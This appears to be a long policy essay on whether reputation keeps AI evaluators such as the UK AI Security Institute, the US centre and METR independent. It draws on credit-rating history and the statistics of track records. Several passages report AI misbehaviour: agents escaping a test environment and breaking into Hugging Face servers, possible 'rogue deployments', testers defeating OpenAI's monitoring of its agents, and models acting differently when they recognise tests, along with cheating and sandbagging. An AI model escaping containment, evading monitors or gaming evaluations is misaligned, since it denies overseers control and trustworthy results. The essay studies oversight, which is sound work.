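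This support came from both parties and from industry, the mix that Carpenter thought made an agency hard to attack. But the supporters only wrote letters and asked questions. None of them made their backing for anything the president wanted conditional on the answers, and so far there is no sign that reports on American models have resumed.

Two proposals would write the centre into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up and amended in the last week of June, would put its present duties into statute and authorise $20 million for it. Some members wanted more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding that amount. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's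 main job is to promote business.

The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. It would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. The centre would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft's provision overriding state AI laws is too broad for most Democrats, and Transformer wrote in the summer that this had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. In November the centre still had an allocation of $10 million and no statute.

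The narrower bill would make the centre more stable. A Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish or remake it by announcement, and scientists might be more willing to join. But as Transformer describes it, the bill would let the centre continue its current work. That would not have kept Burns in his job, since a president can dismiss a director even if the post exists in law. It also would not have kept the centre publishing reports, since a duty to test models does not include a duty to publish the results.

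### AISI's record and its place in government

The British government also renamed its institute in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security". The government announced at the same time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) still reported clear evidence of serious risks to equality and privacy, and found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. AISI has kept some research on social effects, including a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. But a minister had narrowed what the institute would look for, which can prevent awkward findings with less public notice than suppressing them.

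In other respects the institute has done well. Transformer estimates that it has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. Both can be right, because Transformer counts a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, that raises the American total to about $15 million for 2026.

AISI has used the money to build a track record. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, and AI safety non-profits around the world use its testing software. It has also recruited skilled people into government at lower salaries than the private sector pays. Developers publish a model card or system card with each major model, describing its tests and known weaknesses. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list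 several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference in skill. Developers choose whom to credit, the American testers may report some findings only inside government, and a larger staff will find more flaws. Still, a credit in a system card is good evidence of technical ability, since a company has little reason to admit to weaknesses that do not exist. It is weaker evidence of independence, because the developer writes the card and decides which findings to include.

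AISI also has people close to the centre of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the AI adviser to Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister until July 2026. In September, under his successor, Andy Burnham, she became the institute's vice-chair and the security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had become interim director a year earlier. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and shares its findings with regulators.

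AISI's standing in Whitehall has not secured its access to American models. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A good reputation restrains only politicians who answer to the people who hold that opinion. If the White House did ask companies to make AISI wait, as another report had it, British voters had no way to punish it for the request.

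The institute has a more distant relationship with Parliament than with ministers. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting it had requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. By 13 October the institute was giving public evidence alongside senior officials, in a session that also heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). A director who answers to Parliament by statute, as the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility partly does, would have found it harder to keep MPs waiting.

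In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's "invaluable work" but stressed that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it will see a model before release. The committee wanted Parliament to pass targeted laws, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. AISI would then advise while another body enforced the laws, which would be good for AISI's reputation because companies have less reason to fight an adviser than a regulator.

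The government has committed to much less. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers intend to pass, would tighten the rules for hospitals, energy and water companies, data centres and other services, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As Downing Street describes it, the bill covers the targets of attacks and does not give AISI a right to test models.

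### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. It included the warning about control that Burnham read to MPs the next day, and it also assessed the developers' current protective methods. The directors wrote that these have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

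Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and Downing Street put it online within hours. The directors had written that it was highly uncertain how far AI could go in building more capable AI without human involvement. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham reads out that sentence and then adds, in his own words, that the prospect appears to have "come a lot closer in recent months". Within a day, the Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed the Prime Minister's words to the letter. Because the letter is public, anyone can compare the documents and correct this small error. In Washington, the centre's findings stay inside the government, so an official's interpretation might be the only version the public hears.

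The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's response. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he wants the G20, which Britain leads in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. One of the compact's four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies. The Budget also provided another £500 million, split between frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

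None of these measures establishes the institute in statute or gives it a right of access. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models. The institute's gains in November all came from one prime minister's decision to listen to it, and another prime minister could reverse them without going to Parliament.

### What explains the difference?

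The order of events counts against the most appealing explanation for why AISI has fared better than the US centre, which is that AISI has the better record. Burns lost his post before he had done anything as director, and the centre lost its public voice although people in Washington thought highly of its staff. Officials who believed the centre was incompetent would not have let it keep testing models for other agencies. Government support also accounts for part of AISI's record. AISI has six times the centre's money, so it finds more vulnerabilities, and it gets more credit for them because it is allowed to publish.

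Funding raises the same difficulty because politicians provide it. The funding gap between the two institutes dates from the start, when the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI and the American institute received about a tenth of that. But funding has also had effects of its own. Scientists and companies take more notice of a well-funded tester, and the system cards suggest that AISI could find things the developers had missed. With AISI's budget, the American centre might have been more useful to the officials who ignored it in June.

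Staff ties have helped the UK evaluator and hurt the US one. Leung's ties were to the government and lasted through a change of prime minister, while Burns's were to a company that the president's officials disliked. But close ties to ministers can also make it harder to report unwelcome results. Leung advises on policy that rests partly on her own institute's findings, so a finding that the policy was mistaken would be awkward for her as well as for ministers.

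The governments' attitudes probably matter most, and economic interest helps to explain them. As the Commons committee noted, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. When AISI reports serious risks, the developer is usually foreign, so British ministers lose little by publishing the findings and may gain some influence over the technology. When CAISI reports serious risks in an American model, it criticises a company that the administration counts as a national asset against China. The gain from an override, *G* in the inequality, is therefore much larger in Washington. CAISI's publications fit this account, since its assessments of Chinese models continued.

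Party politics adds to the difference. Sunak, a Conservative, founded AISI, and two Labour prime ministers kept it. Burnham told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for its existence. The American institute began under Biden and passed to Trump, who remade many of Biden's creations.

The two countries differ in too many ways for anyone to measure how much each factor contributed. The American centre's own history is a cleaner comparison. Between 2024 and 2026 the president changed, while the centre kept its work and much of its reputation for expertise. Its public reports on American models stopped, and its directors began to come and go. The models also became far more dangerous in those two years, which gave any president more reason for secrecy. Even so, the centre's fortunes followed the government much more closely than the quality of its work.

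### AISI has not yet faced a hard test

AISI's good standing would be better evidence for the power of reputation if the institute had told ministers something they badly did not want to hear, but nothing public shows that it has. The November letter was alarming but not unwelcome. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had picked up calls for government action from within the AI companies. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. A cyberattack that he suspected was AI-enabled had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. The directors gave him expert support for a position he was already moving towards, and the passages he read out named no company.

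A harder verdict would threaten something the government wanted. AISI might find that a model already running in a public service was unsafe, or that Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has a research agreement with the institute, had released a model with weak safeguards. Ministers would then have to weigh the finding against jobs, investment or their own embarrassment. They control the institute's money and appointments, and its founding paper promises to share results "as appropriate", which would let them delay. If something like this has already happened and the testers or ministers settled it privately, the public record would look the same as it does now.

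The institute has come closest to a test in two disputes it did not start. It accepted a narrower remit in 2025 without publicly resisting, and it could not prevent a temporary loss of access to American models in 2026. The Miami standards could be a third test, because Burnham is asking the developers to cooperate while asking AISI to say what they should do. If the draft standards include a requirement that the companies reject, he will have to choose between them and his own testers, and people outside the government will be able to see his choice.

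## Does reputation keep private evaluators honest when developers control access and money?

Ministers cannot delay a private evaluator's report, but the evaluator needs consent, and sometimes money, from the company it tests. Credit rating agencies built their business on a reputation for sound judgement, and for half a century the firms they rate have paid them.

### How rating agencies spent their reputations

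Agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA the highest grade. They once sold their grades to investors, but since the 1970s they have mainly charged the issuers, the companies and banks selling the bonds. An issuer that dislikes a grade can hire another agency, so agencies have a reason to be generous. Their defence was that investors ignore grades they don't trust, and no issuer would pay for a grade that investors ignore. That defence already looked weak in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed without any warning from the agencies. They lost credibility, as Marandola and Sinclair note in *Credit Rating Agencies*, but kept their customers.

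After the 2008 crisis, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, used a formal model to examine the credit rating agencies' defence that reputation keeps them honest. Investors in the model don't know whether an agency always tells the truth or does so only when it pays. The economists found that reputation keeps a self-interested agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main business, it sometimes inflates ratings, and it always does so once its reputation is good enough.

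An example with invented numbers shows why other income matters. Suppose an agency grades one complex product a year and earns a fee only if it gives a high grade. Half the products deserve one, so an honest agency earns half a fee a year on average. A false grade on a bad product earns a full fee immediately but has a one-in-four chance of being exposed, and after exposure nobody buys anything from the agency again. If the agency values each year's income at 80% of the previous year's, its future income is worth four times one year's income (0.8 + 0.8² + … = 4). The expected cost of a false grade is a quarter of that, which is one year's honest income, or half the fee the false grade brings in.

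| Fee for a high grade | Yearly income from other work | Expected cost of a false grade | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | Inflates |
| 100 | 80 | 130 | Stays honest |
| 300 | 80 | 230 | Inflates |

An agency with other income of 80 stays honest until a boom triples the fee for complex products. Similarly, before 2008, securities built from mortgages became a major source of rating agencies' income. Like the weak central banker, a dishonest agency has good reason to behave well for years first, because it can charge more for a false grade once investors trust it.

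Competition between agencies doesn't necessarily help. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models issuers who can look at several agencies' grades and buy only the most favourable, and finds that adding a competitor can make the market work worse. Suppose each agency independently and mistakenly gives a bad bond a top grade one time in five. An issuer who asks three agencies has a 49% chance of getting at least one top grade, and investors never see the other two grades. Bolton and colleagues also expected more grade inflation in good times, when more investors take grades on trust and fewer failures expose bad ones.

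Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, measured rating inflation in 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pool loans and divide them into slices of differing safety. They found that one leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own model supported. The CDOs that gained most from these adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs rated AAA met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. After correcting for both the adjustments and the looser default standard, Griffin and Tang found that the average AAA slice had only the protection expected of BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating.

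These figures show that the grades were too high, but not that fees were the reason. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley argue that reputation keeps ratings sound when investors rely on them for information. They put more of the blame on regulators, whose rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated assets. Banks then want the AAA label whether or not they believe it, and an agency can keep selling labels that no longer inform investors. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, Mandel (2020) likewise defends payment by issuers as a system built on transparency and reputation. Whatever the main cause, the agencies' wish to protect their reputations was not enough to keep the grades accurate.

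### Who pays METR

METR's finances look good compared with those of the rating agencies, since its money comes mainly from donors and none of it from developers. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. That is roughly seven times what CAISI gets in a year, though donors may spread the money over several years. METR has also tightened its rules on gifts. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but it now refuses them.

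Donors have preferences too. Several of METR's supporters give money because they fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so a reader might suspect METR of exaggerating danger to please them, whereas a rating agency is tempted to understate risk. Epoch AI has contracts with several developers but also depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists every gift of $70,000 or more, shows $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. METR names its main supporters on its website but not the amounts they give. Publishing the amounts would let readers judge how much METR depends on each supporter.

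Apollo Research is closer to the agencies' position, because it sells monitoring products to some of the companies whose models it may test. By Mathis and colleagues' reasoning, the key figure is the share of its revenue that comes from those few developers. If hospitals and banks bought most of its products, an angry developer could do it little harm. Even then, reputation would keep Apollo honest only if it lost those other customers after publishing a safety verdict that proved too lenient, and a bank that buys monitoring software may not care about such verdicts.

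Funding policies also don't remove the conflict of interest that arises when evaluators may later work for developers. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* examines when a rating agency's reputation is worth protecting, and includes competition for analysts among the conditions that affect it. An agency that can't keep good analysts produces worse ratings, and the analysts may be thinking about their next employer. Barnes has said that the pay at AI companies limits METR's recruiting. A tester who might apply to a developer next year has a personal reason to criticize it less this year, even if METR itself has none.

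### What developers can remove

METR depends on developers for access, much as the agencies depended on their clients for fees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of which involved the developer. The other three covered open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models. Permission matters at least as much for studying how a company monitors its own AI agents, because METR can't do that from outside.

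METR's own account shows that the terms on which companies give evaluators access have improved. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes what METR conceded to get access.

| Engagement | What the developer could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluations before the pilot | Review the report and refuse approval | Publish once the developer approved |
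| Pilot, early 2026 | Withdraw silently before approving any disclosure, and redact its own non-public information | Publish the industry report without approval |
| Anthropic assessment, August to October 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Say that Anthropic had redacted, and whether findings depended on it |

Silent withdrawal has the same effect as shopping for ratings. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, pushed back only on the more serious redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is defensible on its own, but outsiders know about these choices only because METR disclosed them.

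Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's and would publish its results. The company argues that evaluators should own none of its shares. It is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, though Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

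Such redactions can remove most of the evidence. Over eleven weeks, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left the main conclusions about risk alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, since competitors would want a recipe for faster AI research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't narrow that range because they don't have the data.

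METR partly addresses this problem by judging the redactions itself. In March 2026, it read the full version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had cut and whether its reasons held up (METR, 2026). Readers then have to trust METR's judgment of the redactions instead of Anthropic's.

### Unwelcome findings

METR has published findings that developers probably did not welcome. The pilot report concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, although they could not have made them hard to shut down. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the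 company's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This mix of agreement and disagreement suggests that METR was not trying only to please Anthropic or only to alarm donors.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself. Gyges also rejects a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had drawn with supervisors who work inside banks, because the law puts those supervisors there, whereas Anthropic can make METR leave.

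The objection about authority is hard to answer, but the one about friendships is less decisive, because few people understand frontier models well enough to test them and most of those people know one another. An evaluator could reduce the problem by keeping staff off assessments of companies where they have close friends or partners, and by disclosing that it had done so. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

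Developers may also need METR more than this criticism allows. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and a company that dismissed METR, the best-known evaluator, would have to explain why. But the accord lets each company choose its evaluator, and a company that wanted a more lenient one could stop using METR at the end of an engagement without scandal.

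### October 2026

OpenAI's dealings with METR that autumn tested these arrangements. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI first let outsiders investigate on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice when the data proved too limited. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a contractor for the non-profit Redwood Research, on 26 August. A month later, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident.

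On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged it to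 keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

Thirteen days later, METR published a critical review of the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several previously unreported weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. METR had not checked that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

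The publication counts in favour of both organisations, since OpenAI allowed the test and METR did not go quiet after the dismissals. But a company can fairly easily accept the publication of flaws it has already fixed, and may even look responsible for inviting the testers. A harder case would be a flaw that OpenAI could not fix without delaying a product.

The dismissals could affect METR whichever account is right. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished an employee for dealing with an evaluator it had invited. If OpenAI's is right, it enforced ordinary confidentiality rules, but it has not said publicly what the three employees did, so their former colleagues can't be sure which conversations are safe. An evaluator inside a company learns a great deal from staff who volunteer that a dataset is incomplete or a test unrepresentative. Employees who fear for their jobs are likely to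 answer only what they are asked. METR could therefore learn less even if it kept every right in its contract, and its reputation would not protect the employees who talk to it.

### Cutting the dependence

Mathis and colleagues recommended a "platform-pays" model for credit rating agencies that bears directly on AI testing. The issuer pays a central platform, such as an exchange, which chooses and pays the agency. Issuers could then no longer shop around, and agencies would gain nothing by flattering them. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies in a similar way, but the final law referred the idea to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, for study. According to Mandel, the commission was still holding meetings about other ways to pay agencies in 2019 and 2020. Even the 2008 financial crisis did not bring about this reform, so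 a few worrying AI incidents may not be enough to get testers assigned this way.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect a fee from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. They compare it with the American system for auditing company accounts, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors. Because the clearinghouse would choose the auditor, a developer could not reward a lenient one with repeat business.

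In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, six House members from both parties proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). There are also voluntary standards, such as AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency (METR, 2025).

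| Proposal | What it would change | What it needs from law |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled donations | Evaluators need no money from developers | Nothing |
| A voluntary standard such as AEF-1 | Evaluators can turn down access on worse terms | Nothing, but developers can decline to follow it |
| A clearinghouse with an opt-in fee | Developers neither choose nor directly pay their auditor | An act of Congress to create it, though joining stays optional |
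| Compulsory audits by accredited firms | Developers cannot refuse an audit | A statute that imposes the duty and lets a department accredit auditors |

METR has shown that donors can support a large evaluator without any new law, but access is harder to secure than money. An opt-in clearinghouse would attract developers who expect to do well and might pressure the rest to join, as the Dutch costing exercise has, but a developer with something to hide could still stay out. Only a legal duty would bind that developer, and it would have to cover what auditors may see and publish as well as the audit itself.

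If developers can choose from a list of accredited evaluators, they can still pick the most lenient one. American regulators formally recognised a handful of credit rating agencies from 1975 onwards, and the recognised agencies gave the inflated grades. Cole and Cooley's argument also suggests that once the law requires a certificate, developers will pay for one even if nobody believes it, so auditors will need a good reputation less than they do now.

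The government would also gain influence over the auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh designed their scheme partly because recent Supreme Court rulings, including the one that let the president dismiss a trade commissioner at will, make it harder for federal agencies to be independent. But a clearinghouse that decides who audits whom would also be a federal body, and its heads might be just as easy to dismiss. The House bill would give the power to accredit to the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. A Commerce Secretary who disliked an auditor's verdicts could decline to renew its accreditation, so METR, which already has to keep developers willing to give it access, would also have to avoid displeasing the Secretary.

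## How much can a track record in AI evaluation prove?

A Commerce Secretary or a developer would find it harder to drop an evaluator whose past verdicts had visibly proved right. Central banks can build such a record quickly from monthly inflation figures, but AI evaluators have no comparable measure.

Testers who report that a model adds little risk are in effect predicting that nobody will do serious harm with it. But no office counts the harm that AI models do, and people can disagree about whether an attacker would have succeeded without the model's help. Outsiders can check a verdict only if it names an event and a deadline, and somebody would notice the event. For example, they could check the claim that no outsider will talk a model out of its safety rules within six months, but not the claim that its risk is acceptable.

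### Forty clean verdicts

AISI refuses to call any model "safe". Suppose another body has called 40 models safe, meaning that each would cause no serious failure within a year, and none did. Its error rate could still be well above zero. If each verdict had a 5% chance of being wrong, all 40 would hold up about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

To find the highest error rate p that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence, statisticians ask at what rate a perfect record would turn up only 5% of the time:

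(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.928

p ≈ 7%

If none of a body's verdicts has proved wrong, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3 divided by the number of verdicts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the limit down to 1%, the body would need about 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 clean verdicts.

| Verdicts of "safe" with no known failure | Highest plausible error rate | The same, if only half of all failures come to light |
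|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 40 | 7% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

The last column is probably more realistic, since a company that loses data to an attacker may never learn which model the attacker used. The calculation also assumes that the verdicts fail independently. If the body used the same tests for all 40 models and those tests fail to detect a certain trick, the 40 verdicts together provide closer to one verdict's worth of evidence.

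Estimates of the risk of rare disasters are even harder to check. In November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low. The chance of no catastrophe would have been 99% if the risk was 1%, and 90% if it was 10%. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore favours the 1% estimate over the 10% estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

### Telling a good evaluator from a mediocre one

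Comparing two evaluators' overall accuracy takes fewer cases. Suppose readers think an evaluator is equally likely to be 90% or 70% accurate. They can update that belief after each checked verdict, as the public does when it tries to tell a firm institution from a weak one.

1. A correct verdict multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29.
2. A wrong verdict multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.33. One mistake therefore cancels more than four correct verdicts.
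3. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A correct verdict adds 0.251 and a wrong one subtracts 1.099.
4. If the evaluator really is right 90% of the time, the average gain per verdict is 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.116.
5. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a total of 3.00, the natural logarithm of 20. Dividing 3.00 by 0.116 gives about 26 verdicts.

The number of verdicts needed also depends on luck. Twelve correct verdicts in a row would be enough, but even an evaluator who is right 90% of the time has only a 28% chance of starting with such a run. Small differences in quality take many more verdicts to establish. Telling an evaluator who is right 95% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time takes about 180 checked verdicts.

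Being right is also easy when few models are dangerous. If one model in twenty is dangerous, someone who calls every model safe without testing any will be right 95% of the time. The 26 verdicts are evidence of skill only if they include a fair number of warnings, and warnings are the hardest verdicts to check.

### Why warnings rarely get checked

When a developer holds a model back because of an evaluator's warning, the evaluator never learns whether the warning was right. Similarly, a bank learns whether its borrowers repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. An evaluator could raise ten false alarms, see developers act on all of them, and still have no errors on its record.

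Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised doubts about its claims for the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the claims smelled "overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves.

Other developers' models eventually offer a partial check on a warning about a withheld model. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months at cyber tasks, so the public can see fairly soon what a similar ability makes possible. But by then defenders have had months to repair their software. If few attacks follow, the warning may have been wrong or the repairs may have worked.

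Repairs to the model itself cause similar confusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a programme in which internal and external testers look for ways round the model's safeguards, and the company fixes what they find and reruns the attacks to check that they no longer work. Anyone who reads a tester's warning and tries the attack after release will probably see it fail, and may conclude that the tester exaggerated.

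Models also change faster than anyone can follow up on them. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the model took over a simulated company network called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI's first finding had been accurate, but within weeks it no longer described the latest version.

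The last difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but recognises four out of five tests and behaves well in those. It will break the rule in only 2% of tests, so testers who measure correctly will still report a rate five times too low for ordinary use. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), evaluators already had to consider this with OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so its confidence in the test depended partly on the company whose model it was testing.

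### How forecasts have fared

Forecasts of what models will be able to do avoid most of these problems, because researchers can check them against each new model whether or not anybody acts on them. Most use the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

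AISI applies the method to cyber tasks but requires an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the curve as a fit to past results, not intended as a prediction. But governments use the trend to prepare, so it matters whether the trend continues.

Others made explicit predictions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the leading models would reach a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead predicted that growth would level off without another breakthrough, using a curve that matched METR's until about July 2026 and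 then flattened.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

| Estimate or forecast | What it implied | What happened |
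|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Horizons double every 7 months | They were doubling every 3.6 months by November 2026 |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber horizons double every 8 months | AISI revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber horizons double every 4.7 months | Two new models far exceeded the trend by May |
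| *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, February 2026 | Progress flattens after mid-2026 | Horizons were still doubling in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |

Five of the six forecasts were too low, and only Cotra's second forecast looks too high. The errors were large enough to matter, since a horizon that doubles every 8 months grows almost threefold in a year, compared with almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. But the six are not independent tests, because the same few models proved several of them wrong.

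The direction of the errors is some evidence of the forecasters' honesty. Some politicians suspect AI testers of exaggerating danger, and testers who wanted to alarm people would have tended to guess too high. The record is weaker evidence about harm, because a model's ability to finish a long task does not show how often people will misuse it.

Testers are also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. AISI's cyber trend relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network, which it had spent five months building. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’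 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

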